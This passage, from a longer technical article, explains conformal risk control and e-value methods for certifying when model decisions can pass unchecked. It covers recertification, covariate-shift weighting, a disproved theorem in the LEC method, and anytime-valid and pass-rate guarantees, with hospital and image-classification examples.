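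In the X-ray application, a model wrote a report from each image. Software extracted 14 findings from the model's report and from a radiologist's report on the same image. A mismatch counted as 1 if the radiologist had marked the finding as present, and as 0.5 otherwise. The score used 12 measures of uncertainty, including how much several reports generated from the same image agreed.

This was the hardest test of sample size because it used only 100 calibration reports, but the results were still close to the targets. If the loss is divided by 14, its largest possible value, the single-case gap is at most 1/101, or about 0.14 wrong findings per incoming report.

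Averages over repeated splits are useful for checking the code, measuring how much of the allowance a rule uses and counting the cases it passes. They are weaker evidence that the guarantee will hold in practice. Random splitting makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable, so the theory already implied that the average loss would stay within the target, except on the drug data, where the shift was deliberate. A hospital's next patients may differ from its past ones in ways that splitting old data can't reveal.

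The 100 splits reuse the same cases, so they provide less evidence about new data than 100 separate studies would. The average loss can also be close to the target even when the loss for some calibration sets is well above it. The applications included no competing methods. For single decisions, conformal risk control would have given the same results on the data without a shift.

### Certifying actions with e-values

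Bai and Ramdas look for unused allowance in any valid procedure, using a more general link between e-values and decisions. Suppose the loss of each possible action a depends on an unknown state s, such as whether a case is bad. For each state, the user has an e-value Eₛ, whose expectation is at most 1 if s is the true state. These e-values certify every action for which

L(s, a) ≤ αEₛ for every state s.

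The user can choose any certified action after seeing the data. In the true state, its loss is at most αEₛ, so its expected loss is at most α.

Suppose a hospital can pass a scan, give it a quick look or read it fully. If the scan is bad, the expected losses are 1, 0.3 and 0. With a target α of 10% and an e-value of 6 against the state "bad", the limit on the loss is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The hospital can't pass the scan, but a quick look is enough. An e-value below 1/α can therefore be useful when there are actions between passing and a full read.

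The link also works in reverse, as it did with E = ψ/α for a single case. If a procedure is valid, dividing the loss of its chosen action by α in each state gives valid e-values that certify that action. Bai and Ramdas call this two-way link generalized e-closure, after a principle from multiple testing.

If one of these e-values has an expectation below 1, and the user can calculate the shortfall, the user can enlarge the e-value until its expectation is 1. The larger e-value may certify less cautious actions. Bai and Ramdas call this step recertification.

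### Spending the unused allowance

In conformal risk control, the user can calculate exactly how far the miss rate falls below the target α for any set of n + 1 cases. The user holds out each case in turn, runs the rule on the other n, and records the loss on the held-out case. If the n + 1 losses total at most α(n + 1) for every possible set, the rule is valid for exchangeable data. A valid rule must also meet this bound for every set, because a random ordering of any one set is itself exchangeable data.

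For an observed calibration set, recertification works as follows:

1. Add a possible new case z to the calibration set.
2. Hold out each of the n + 1 cases in turn, apply the current rule to the others and add up the losses.
3. Subtract this total from α(n + 1) to find the unused allowance.
4. Allow the loss on z to rise by 1/(n + 1) of the unused allowance.
5. Repeat this for every possible z, and choose the least cautious action that keeps within all these limits.

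In any set of n + 1 cases, the new rule raises each held-out loss by at most an equal share of the gap between the old total loss and α(n + 1). The new total is therefore still at most α(n + 1), so the new rule is valid. It is never more cautious than the old one, and the user can repeat the steps on it.

Bai and Ramdas illustrate this with an example that has two calibration cases, a 50% target, and two types of case, H and L. We can think of the action as the probability a of passing the next case. The expected loss is a for type H and a/2 for type L. The 50% target allows a total loss of 1.5 across the two calibration cases and the next case.

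Standard conformal risk control reserves 1 for the new case's loss. But the loss can't exceed *a*, so Yeh and colleagues' sharper version reserves only *a*. Recertification starts from that version.

| Calibration cases | Standard | Sharper bound | One round | Two rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and H | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H and L | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.617 | 0.622 | 0.625 |
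| L and L | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.828 | 0.875 |

In the bottom row, both calibration cases are of type L and a is 0.75. If the new case is H, the three cases are H, L and L. Holding out H gives a loss of 0.75. Holding out either L leaves one H and one L for calibration, so a is 0.60 and the loss is 0.30 each time. The three losses total 1.35, which leaves 0.15 unused. A third of this is 0.05, so a can rise to 0.80.

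If the new case is L, the three held-out losses are 0.375 each and 0.375 remains unused. The loss on L can rise by 0.125, enough for a to reach 1. But the hospital doesn't know the type of the new case, so it must use the lower value, 0.80. With two H calibration cases, a can't rise at all, because three H cases already use the full 1.5.

Most of the improvement in this table comes from the sharper bound. Recertification adds nothing in the top row and 0.125 in the bottom row, even after infinitely many rounds.

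### When no further improvement is possible

Bai and Ramdas prove that repeated recertification leads to a rule that nobody can improve without making some calibration sets worse. Any other valid rule that is less cautious for one calibration set must be more cautious for another. The proof needs two conditions beyond the usual ones for conformal risk control:

- The loss is a convex function of the action, so an action halfway between two others has at most their average loss.
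- The available actions form a continuous interval.

In the limit of the example, the sets HHH, HHL and HLL use the full allowance of 1.5. LLL uses only 1.31, so even a rule that can't be improved may leave some allowance unused. Another rule, which passes with probabilities 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, is also valid and can't be improved. Taking the higher of the two rules' probabilities in each row would give 0.50, 0.625 and 0.90, but the total for HLL would then be 1.525, which exceeds the allowance.

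The interval condition matters even in this small example. Suppose the only allowed probabilities are 0, 0.50, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. Recertification would permit 0.80 in the bottom row, but the next allowed value after 0.75 is 0.90, so the rule stays at 0.75 even though 0.90 would be valid. Bai and Ramdas find such improvements with a different procedure, which visits each possible calibration set once and makes the action for that set as permissive as the actions for the other sets allow. This procedure doesn't need convex losses, but it requires a finite number of possible cases.

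If a hospital passes every scan that scores below a cut-off, the loss jumps as the cut-off rises, so the convexity condition fails. Recertification would still be valid, but it might stop before reaching the best rule. It also has little to gain when scores are continuous and the calibration set is large, because the miss rate is already close to the target. With 1,000 calibration cases, the gap is at most 1/(n + 1), or less than 0.1 percentage points, if some case always fails.

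### Image classification with CIFAR-100

Bai and Ramdas tested recertification on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes that form 20 groups of five. For each image, the system could answer with one class, a group of five or all 100 classes. The loss was 0 if the answer included the true class, 0.5 if it had to move up one level to include it (from class to group, or from group to all classes), and 1 if it had to move up two levels.

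Each of the 300 random splits had 50 calibration images and 16 test images, and the classifier was trained beforehand. In the main experiment, the system gave more specific answers when the classifier was more confident. The sharper bound made no difference here, so all the improvement came from recertification.

| Target | Realised loss: standard | Realised loss: 500 rounds | Mean labels: standard | Mean labels: 500 rounds |
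|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22% | 1.81% | 55.06 | 51.58 |
| 5% | 4.05% | 4.80% | 32.97 | 30.06 |
| 10% | 9.05% | 9.88% | 19.40 | 17.03 |
| 15% | 14.21% | 14.95% | 10.77 | 8.92 |

At the 15% target, the mean number of labels fell by 17%, which overstates the improvement most users would see. The standard method already gave a single class for 86% of images, and the mean of 10.77 implies that about 10% got all 100 labels, enough to account for most of the mean. On a measure that rewards answers that are both correct and specific, the score rose only from 70.6% to 71.0%.

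In a second experiment, the system used the same mix of specific and general answers for every image. At the 2% target, standard conformal risk control had a realised loss of only 0.04% and gave 99.5 labels on average. The sharper bound on the unknown loss raised the realised loss to 1.96% and reduced the average to 78 labels, and recertification added nothing. At the 15% target, the realised loss rose from 13.94% to 14.46% with the sharper bound and to 14.78% after recertification. It is therefore worth checking first whether a sharper bound is available.

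### Computing cost

With K possible outcomes for the new case, one round of recertification requires about nK recalibrations of the rule, each with one calibration case replaced. The model doesn't need retraining. Each further round takes more computation because it replaces more cases.

When every image had the same mix of answers, the rule depended only on how many calibration images had each of three types of error, so a table with 1,326 entries covered every possibility. Every test image could use the same table. A desktop computer completed 500 rounds in about 0.2 seconds.

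The version that used the classifier's confidence needed a separate calculation for each image. Standard calibration took 0.003 milliseconds and one round took 0.004, but 500 rounds took about 3 milliseconds at the 2% target and 138 at 15%. One round gave 10% to 26% of the improvement, and the first 50 gave at least 95% in every setting, so most users could stop well before 500.

These times would not hold for a large calibration set. Without shortcuts, the number of entries for each image roughly doubles with every additional calibration case that can have a positive loss. About 27% of the images can, so a set of 50 would contain 13 or 14 such cases and a set of 1,000 about 270. Bai and Ramdas reduce the number of entries by grouping equivalent cases, but exact calculation can still require too much computation. If the loss can take infinitely many values, even one round requires a proof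 that the new action is safe for all of them, since checking a sample of values isn't enough.

### Using more of the allowance in batches

For batches, Bai and Ramdas improve the version of e-BH that divides all the e-values by one random number. That version treats the passed cases as if each had the smallest e-value among them, so larger e-values can go partly unused. The new rule also draws one number U between 0 and 1. It passes the r cases with the largest e-values, for the largest r at which

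U ≤ (α/m) × (r × the r-th largest e-value + the sum of all smaller e-values).

For the batch with e-values of 24, 11, 6 and 1 and a 20% target, the results are as follows.

| | Two pass | Three pass | Four pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared random divisor | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Recertified rule | 5% | 75% | 20% |

With the same U, the recertified rule passes every case the shared divisor passes, and sometimes more. It requires only sorting and adding the e-values.

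The improvement can be much larger than in this example. In one simulation with independent data and 100 hypotheses, ten of them false, the recertified rule found 32% of the false ones at a 10% target. Random divisors found 22%, and the methods without randomization found at most 6%. The recertified rule's error rate was close to 9%, the most its guarantee allows when 90 of the 100 hypotheses are true.

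Giving each hypothesis its own random divisor produced almost the same error rate but found fewer of the false hypotheses. The number found therefore depends on how a rule divides the allowance among the cases, as well as on how much of it the rule uses. Bai and Ramdas show that the recertified rule also controls the share of misses in conformal selection, where the hospital doesn't know which cases are bad.

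## What the guarantee averages over and what breaks it

The bound 𝔼[Lψ] ≤ α averages over both new cases and calibration sets. A hospital uses one calibration set at a time, so every patient it sees before the next recalibration faces the same threshold. If that threshold is too high by chance, the miss rate is too high for all of those patients.

Suppose a hospital calibrates on 19 bad cases and wants a conditional miss rate of at most 10%. The p-value rule passes a new case if at most one of the 19 has a score at or below its own, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. The true miss rate is the proportion of all bad cases that score below it. This exceeds 10% exactly when at most one of the 19 calibration cases comes from the lowest-scoring 10% of bad cases. If the cases are independent and no scores tie, the probability of this is

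0.9¹⁹ + 19 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁸ = 0.135 + 0.285 = 0.42.

Mukherjee and colleagues note that the miss rate for a threshold at the k-th lowest of n scores follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. Here that is Beta(2, 18), whose mean is 2/20, or 10%. If 100 hospitals each calibrated on their own 19 bad cases, their miss rates would average about 10%, but about 42 hospitals would miss more than 10% of bad cases and about 8 would miss more than 20%.

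A larger calibration set reduces how far the miss rate exceeds its target, but not how often. The standard deviation of the miss rate falls from 6.5 percentage points with 19 bad cases to 3.0 with 99 and 0.9 with 999. But Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) calculate in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* that 48% of calibration sets with 500 cases still lead to an error rate above a 10% target.

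### Guarantees for most calibration sets

A hospital can instead ask for a threshold that meets the target for at least 95% of calibration sets. In their study of oral cancer referral, Mukherjee and colleagues choose the highest threshold for which this holds. With 29 patients who need referral, the threshold is the lowest of their scores. The miss rate exceeds 10% only if none of the 29 comes from the lowest-scoring 10% of such patients, which has probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With 28 patients the probability is 5.2%, so 29 is the minimum for 90% sensitivity with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing the same miss rate only on average takes 9 patients. For a miss rate of 1%, the minimum rises to 299 with 95% confidence and 99 on average.

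With 61 such patients, the average guarantee allows a threshold at the sixth-lowest score, but the stricter guarantee allows only the third-lowest. In testing, the stricter threshold missed 5.0% of patients who needed referral, compared with 9.4% for the other threshold. It also referred 39% of patients who did not need referral, compared with 21%.

The e-value rule can provide this kind of guarantee if the hospital lowers its target. By Markov's inequality, if the average miss rate is at most 0.5%, the miss rate exceeds 10% for at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of calibration sets. But a 0.5% target requires at least 199 bad cases, and using the distribution of the ranks requires far fewer.

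*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) describes two general methods for other losses. Risk-controlling prediction sets give high-probability guarantees for losses that never increase as the decision becomes more cautious. Learn then Test doesn't require the loss to move in one direction. It treats the choice of threshold as a multiple-testing problem, so it tests the hypothesis that the expected loss is too high at each threshold and corrects for the number of tests.

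The choice of statistical bound can greatly change how many calibration cases these methods need. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) considers 200 calibration cases, a 10% limit on the share of errors among passed cases, and 90% confidence. Even if the model makes no errors on the calibration cases it passes, a bound from Hoeffding's inequality needs 380 passed cases, more than the 200 available, while an exact binomial bound needs 73.

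### Subgroups

Neither kind of guarantee protects every group of patients. Suppose 90% of a hospital's bad cases come from one group and the rest from another. If the hospital misses 5% of the cases in the first group and 55% in the second, its overall miss rate is 10%. In the oral cancer study, the threshold found 58 of the 61 patients with cancer, about the same proportion as for all patients needing referral. But the guarantee covered cancer and precancerous disorders together, so it would have allowed a much higher miss rate for cancer alone.

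Zhou and Wang found that the error rate of a system for detecting AI-generated images varied widely between image generators. With a 20% limit on errors among accepted images, the rate was 0–2% for two generators and 23–30% for two others.

If the hospital knows the groups in advance, it can calibrate a threshold for each, but every group then needs enough bad cases of its own. A model can also do badly on a group that nobody defined.

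### When new cases come from a different population

The guarantee can also fail if the proportions of different groups change between calibration and use. Zhou and Wang tested this in a simulation with six groups, using an exact binomial threshold with a 10% target and 90% confidence. When all six groups appeared in both the calibration and test data, the threshold never exceeded its error limit in 100 trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it exceeded the limit in 27 trials. Calibrating thresholds on separate groups and using the lowest one reduced this to 1 in 100, but the share of cases accepted fell from 62% to 2%.

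Bai and Jin extend their e-value to covariate shift, a change in which the mix of cases can differ but cases with the same features x must still have the same distribution of outcomes. The weight w(x) is the frequency of cases with features x in the new population divided by their frequency in the calibration population. For example, if older patients made up half of the calibration population and make up three-quarters of the new one, each older patient has a weight of 1.5 and each younger patient a weight of 0.5.

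Let W be the sum of the weights of all n + 1 cases. The weighted e-value is the smallest value over ℓ of

W × 1{s(xₙ₊₁) ≤ t(ℓ)} / (Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ1{s(xᵢ) ≤ t(ℓ)} + wₙ₊₁ℓ1{s(xₙ₊₁) ≤ t(ℓ)}),

where the hospital also uses the weights to find t(ℓ). With γ = α, a new case passes if

(wₙ₊₁ + Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ1{s(xᵢ) ≤ s(xₙ₊₁)}) / W ≤ α.

In the example with 19 calibration cases and a 10% target, a new case between ranks 10 and 11 had one bad calibration case below it and passed with (1 + 1)/20 = 10%. If ten of the 19 patients are older, including the bad case at rank 9, the calibration weights add to 10 × 1.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 19.5.

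| New patient between ranks 10 and 11 | Weighted estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | (0.5 + 1.5)/20 = 10% | Pass |
| Older | (1.5 + 1.5)/21 = 14.3% | Check |

The proof changes in only one place. Given the n + 1 cases but not which of them is new, case j is now the new one with probability wⱼ/W instead of 1/(n + 1). With Aⱼ equal to 1 for cases below the symmetric threshold and 0 otherwise, the expected ratio is

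Σⱼ (wⱼ/W) × W LⱼAⱼ / (Σᵢ wᵢLᵢAᵢ) = 1,

or 0 if there are no losses below the threshold. If the hospital knows the weights, the guarantee therefore holds for any number of calibration cases, as it does without a shift. Bai and Jin prove the same for the batch version. Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes nothing, so the hospital needs to know only their relative sizes.

The weights also limit which cases can pass. If 100 calibration cases have weights adding up to 100, a new case with a weight of 20 has an estimate of at least 20/120, or 17%, and can't pass at a 10% target. Such a case belongs to a type that is common in the new population but rare in the calibration set, so the hospital has little evidence about it. Weights can't correct for a type that never occurred in the calibration population, or for a change in the disease that makes patients with the same scan more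 likely to be ill.

Hospitals usually have to estimate the weights. If the estimates come from separate data and converge to the true weights, Bai and Jin guarantee, under some continuity conditions, that the expected loss is at most α in the limit as the samples grow. With a finite sample, it can exceed α. Suppose passing everything below some threshold gives an expected loss of 15% for older patients and 5% for younger ones. A hospital that thinks 60% of its new patients are older estimates the overall loss at 11%, but if the true share is 75%, the loss is 12.5%. In Bai and Jin's experiments on drug data with estimated weights, the loss stayed within the targets, but the shift was mild.

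They also offer some protection against bad weights. The hospital builds a second model that estimates each case's expected loss from its features. It then adjusts the weights until the weighted average of these estimates over the calibration cases equals their plain average over the new cases, with cases above a certain cut-off counting as zero in both. In large samples, the expected loss is then at most α if either the weights or the loss model is right, which statisticians call double robustness. If the loss model is right, the average for the new cases is close to their true expected loss, and the adjusted weights reproduce that average even if they are wrong in other respects.

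This method requires many new cases, though the hospital doesn't need their labels. Bai and Jin don't prove double robustness for estimated weights without the adjustment. If both models are wrong, the guarantee can fail no matter how large the samples are.

### A threshold fitted to the share of errors

Exchangeability alone doesn't make every sensible-looking rule valid. *LEC* (2025) presents a method for deciding which answers of a language model to accept. It aims to limit P(bad | passed), the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, and starts from the fact that

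P(bad | passed) ≤ α exactly when 𝔼[(L − α)ψ] ≤ 0,

provided that the rule sometimes passes a case. Each bad case that passes adds 1 − α to a running total, and each good case subtracts α. The method sorts the calibration cases by score and chooses the highest score at which the total is −1 or less. If there is none, it passes nothing.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) showed that this rule can exceed its target. *LEC*, which has the same first and last authors, had claimed in a theorem that exchangeability was enough.

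Three cases are enough to show the problem. Their scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and only the middle one is bad. Each is equally likely to be the new case, and the other two form the calibration set. With a target of 50%, a good case subtracts 0.5 and a bad one adds 0.5.

| New case | Calibration totals | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, score 0.1 | +0.5, 0 | None | Check |
| Bad, score 0.2 | −0.5, −1 | 0.3 | Pass |
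| Good, score 0.3 | −0.5, 0 | None | Check |

The calibration set looks safe enough only when the bad case is missing from it. That happens exactly when the bad case is the new one, so every case the rule passes is bad.

According to Wang and colleagues, the faulty step in *LEC*'s proof replaces the new case's expected loss at the fitted threshold with the average loss over all n + 1 cases at that threshold. In the example, the new case contributes 0.5 with probability 1/3, so the expectation of (L − α)ψ is 1/6. The average over all three cases is (−0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5)/3 = −1/6 when the threshold is 0.3, and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is −1/18. The two expectations differ because the threshold depends on which case is new.

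The cases in the paper's counterexample are independent, so assuming independence would not make the claim true. The score is uniform between 0 and 1, and a case is bad if its score is between 0.1 and 0.2 or above 0.6.

| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad cases among those passed | 0% | 50% | 25% | 20% | 16.7% | 37.5% | 50% |

With a 20% target, the safe thresholds are those up to 0.125 and those from 0.5 to 0.625. Wang and colleagues calculated the result exactly for 25 calibration cases, using the 3,276 ways the cases can fall into the four score ranges. The rule passes nothing for 54% of calibration sets. Overall it passes 26.0% of new cases, and 20.8% of those are bad.

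An excess of 0.8 percentage points is enough to disprove the theorem, though it may not worry many users. Wang and colleagues trace the excess to fitting the threshold to only 25 of the 26 cases. If the rule could use all 26, the expectation of (L − α)ψ would be −0.0227. Using only 25 adds 0.0248, which raises it above zero, to +0.0021.

Bai and Jin's proof avoids the faulty step because its threshold T uses every case's true loss, including the new one's. In the three-case example with a 50% target, the losses below the threshold can add up to at most 1.5. The hospital doesn't know the new loss and assumes it is 1, which gives thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in the three rows. T is 0.3 in every row because the true losses add up to only 1. At T, the ratio is 3 when the new case is the bad one and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. The product of the hospital's e-value and the loss is never larger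 than this ratio, so the product's expectation is also at most 1.

The proof limits the expected loss per incoming case or, with e-BH, the expected share of misses in a batch. It does not limit P(bad | passed).

To repair *LEC*, Wang and colleagues start from a threshold shown on separate data to be safe by some margin, then search only a limited number of calibration scores above it. On a set of common-sense questions with a 20% target, this raised the share of accepted answers from 67% to 78% for one language model, with an error rate of 7.8%. In the four-range counterexample, the repaired method can't go beyond its starting threshold of 0.1.

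### Losses that can rise with more caution

The running total in *LEC* is hard to control because it can fall as the threshold rises. Conformal risk control has the same problem when a more cautious setting can increase the loss on some cases. Aldirawi and colleagues show how the failure depends on the number of settings the user tries.

Suppose 100 settings each have an expected loss of 40%, independently of one another, and one more setting, the most cautious, never has any loss. The target is 20% and there are 19 calibration cases. Conformal risk control accepts a setting if its calibration losses add up to at most 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3. Each unsafe setting passes with probability 2.3%, so the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the expected loss on a new case is about 36%. With only 10 unsafe settings, the expected loss would be about 8%. With 100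 unsafe settings and 99 calibration cases, it would be well under 1%, because an unsafe setting would almost never pass.

For independent cases and losses between 0 and 1, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds α by at most

√(log(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n log(2m))),

where m is the number of settings. The bound also requires the most cautious setting to have an expected loss of at most α. For large m, the excess is of order √(log m / n). With 100 settings it is at most 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases, 1.8 for 10,000 and 0.6 for 100,000. Doubling the number of settings to 200 raises the first figure only to 6.1.

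A user can keep the original guarantee by subtracting this excess from the target, if the most cautious setting meets the lower target. But with 1,000 cases and 100 settings, a 5% target would become negative. A better proof wouldn't reduce the excess much, because for some distributions it is of this order of magnitude.

As another remedy, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The new loss can't rise as the settings become more cautious, so the usual guarantee applies. The method works well only if the original loss nearly had this property. In the example with 100 unsafe settings, almost every case has a loss of 1 at some more cautious setting, so the user would end up close to the most cautious setting.

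Wang and colleagues point out that if 𝔼[(L − α)ψ] is at most β, the share of errors among passed cases can exceed α by as much as β/r, where r is the proportion of cases that pass. If a quarter of the cases pass, a β of 1 percentage point allows the share to exceed α by up to 4 percentage points. Angelopoulos's stability method bounds this kind of excess, and Wang and colleagues build on it by requiring a safety margin large enough to cancel the excess.

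The running-total shortcut for single cases relies on the fact that a lower threshold never increases the loss, but Bai and Jin's proof that the e-value is valid doesn't. The proof does require that the loss of a passed case is the same at every threshold. Suppose the threshold also determines how many pixels the software marks as polyp. The ratio would then contain the loss at T, which the hospital can't compute, while the patient would experience the loss at the threshold the hospital actually uses. The inequality between the two ratios wouldn't bound that loss. Conformal risk control can handle such a threshold, provided that marking more pixels never increases the loss.

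### Recalibrating as data arrive

A hospital that keeps collecting labelled cases will want to update its threshold, and each update is another chance for the error rate to exceed the target. Hultberg and colleagues show that if a guarantee holds with 95% probability at each sample size separately, under mild conditions the error rate will still exceed the target at infinitely many sample sizes.

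Hultberg and colleagues define anytime-valid risk control as a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on a new case is at most α after every update. The method still picks the highest threshold at which the average calibration loss is at most the target minus a margin, but the margin must cover all sample sizes at once. It shrinks at the rate √(log log n / n), and they prove that no margin that shrinks faster can give this guarantee. For a 10% target and 95% confidence, the formulas in their paper give the following margins in percentage points.

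| What the guarantee covers | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The average over calibration sets | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 95% of calibration sets of one size | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| All sample sizes at once, with 95% probability | 3.5 | 1.2 |

Most of the extra margin therefore comes from requiring the guarantee to hold with high probability. Making it hold at every sample size adds only 0.7 points with 1,000 cases. But the hospital has to wait longer before it can start, because the margin is larger than the target until there are 66 calibration cases. The method assumes that cases are independent and that more caution never increases the loss.

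E-values had already provided a way to do this. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, set up a separate series of bets for each threshold, under the hypothesis that its expected loss is at least the target. The bettor starts with $1, and after each labelled case the money is multiplied by

1 + λ(target − loss),

where the bettor can choose a new λ before each case. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's to a whole sequence, then says that the money ever reaches $20 with probability at most 5%. The hospital uses a threshold only if the bets against it and against all more cautious thresholds have reached $20.

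With a 10% target, the largest possible λ is 1/0.9. Each case without a miss then multiplies the money by 1.11, so it takes 29 such cases in a row to reach $20. The oral cancer study has the same minimum, because both minimums are the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is below 5%. But at this λ, a single miss would permanently reduce the money to zero. With λ = 0.5, the bettor needs 62 cases without a miss, or 75 cases if one is a miss.

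Once a hospital starts passing cases unchecked, it no longer learns which of them are misses. If it updated its threshold using only the cases it had checked, the calibration set would leave out the unchecked cases, which are the ones that matter. Xu and colleagues solve this by having the user check each case at random with a known probability q, which can depend on the case's features, and count any loss found as 1/q times as large. A hospital that checks a tenth of its scans at random would count every miss it finds as ten. The bets then have to be smaller, so with a 10% target the hospital needs 299 scans without an observed miss to reach $20, but it has to check only about 30 of them.

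### How many cases pass, and whether that is useful

A rule that passes nothing meets all of these guarantees. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) object that Bai and Jin's method provides a single threshold for trusting the model, with no lower limit on the proportion of cases that pass. Bai and Jin show which score yields the most reward, but only in the limit of a large calibration set, so a user with a finite sample has no guarantee about the reward either. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) similarly write that a certificate of low risk can be "vacuously safe" if the system abstains on nearly everything.

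The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on what the hospital needs to promise. A hospital doesn't need labels to count how many new scans pass, so it can find out within days whether the rule saves any work. It needs a guarantee in advance if it has to plan staffing around the rule or sign a contract for a certain level of automation. It also needs labels if the benefit of passing a case depends on whether the case was good.

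Yu and Liu propose a joint certificate for three quantities:

- the average loss among passed cases, which must be at most α;
- the proportion of cases that pass, which must be at least some minimum;
- the usefulness of the rule, for which the certificate gives a lower limit.

Usefulness is the expected value gained from passed cases minus the expected loss from the others. If passing a scan saves three minutes and sending one for checking adds a minute, a rule that passes 60% of scans has a usefulness of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 minutes per scan.

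The user fixes a list of candidate settings in advance, each with one threshold for the model's output and another for abstaining. Separate labelled data then give a confidence bound on each of the three quantities for every setting. Among the settings that meet the first two requirements, the method picks the one with the highest lower bound on usefulness. If no setting meets them, it reports that the task is infeasible. All three bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the loss doesn't move in one direction as the thresholds change.

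This is a high-probability guarantee, so it needs larger margins than the e-value rule, and it requires independent cases, not just exchangeable ones. On a collection of photographs in which the model labelled every pixel, Yu and Liu could certify acceptance rates up to 22 percentage points higher than with bounds from Hoeffding's inequality, but the Hoeffding bounds did better on a second collection.

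Liu and colleagues study the same two promises, low risk and a minimum pass rate, when the population changes. The hospital then needs labelled cases from the old population to check the risk and unlabelled cases from the new one to check the pass rate. If it knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both promises for every such shift, however much data it has. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the population consists of predefined groups and that all cases in a group have the same weight.

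The method certified both promises in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings with the exact weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. None of these certificates was wrong. When a question-answering system was moved from one standard question set to another, which was based on news articles, the method did not certify any threshold.
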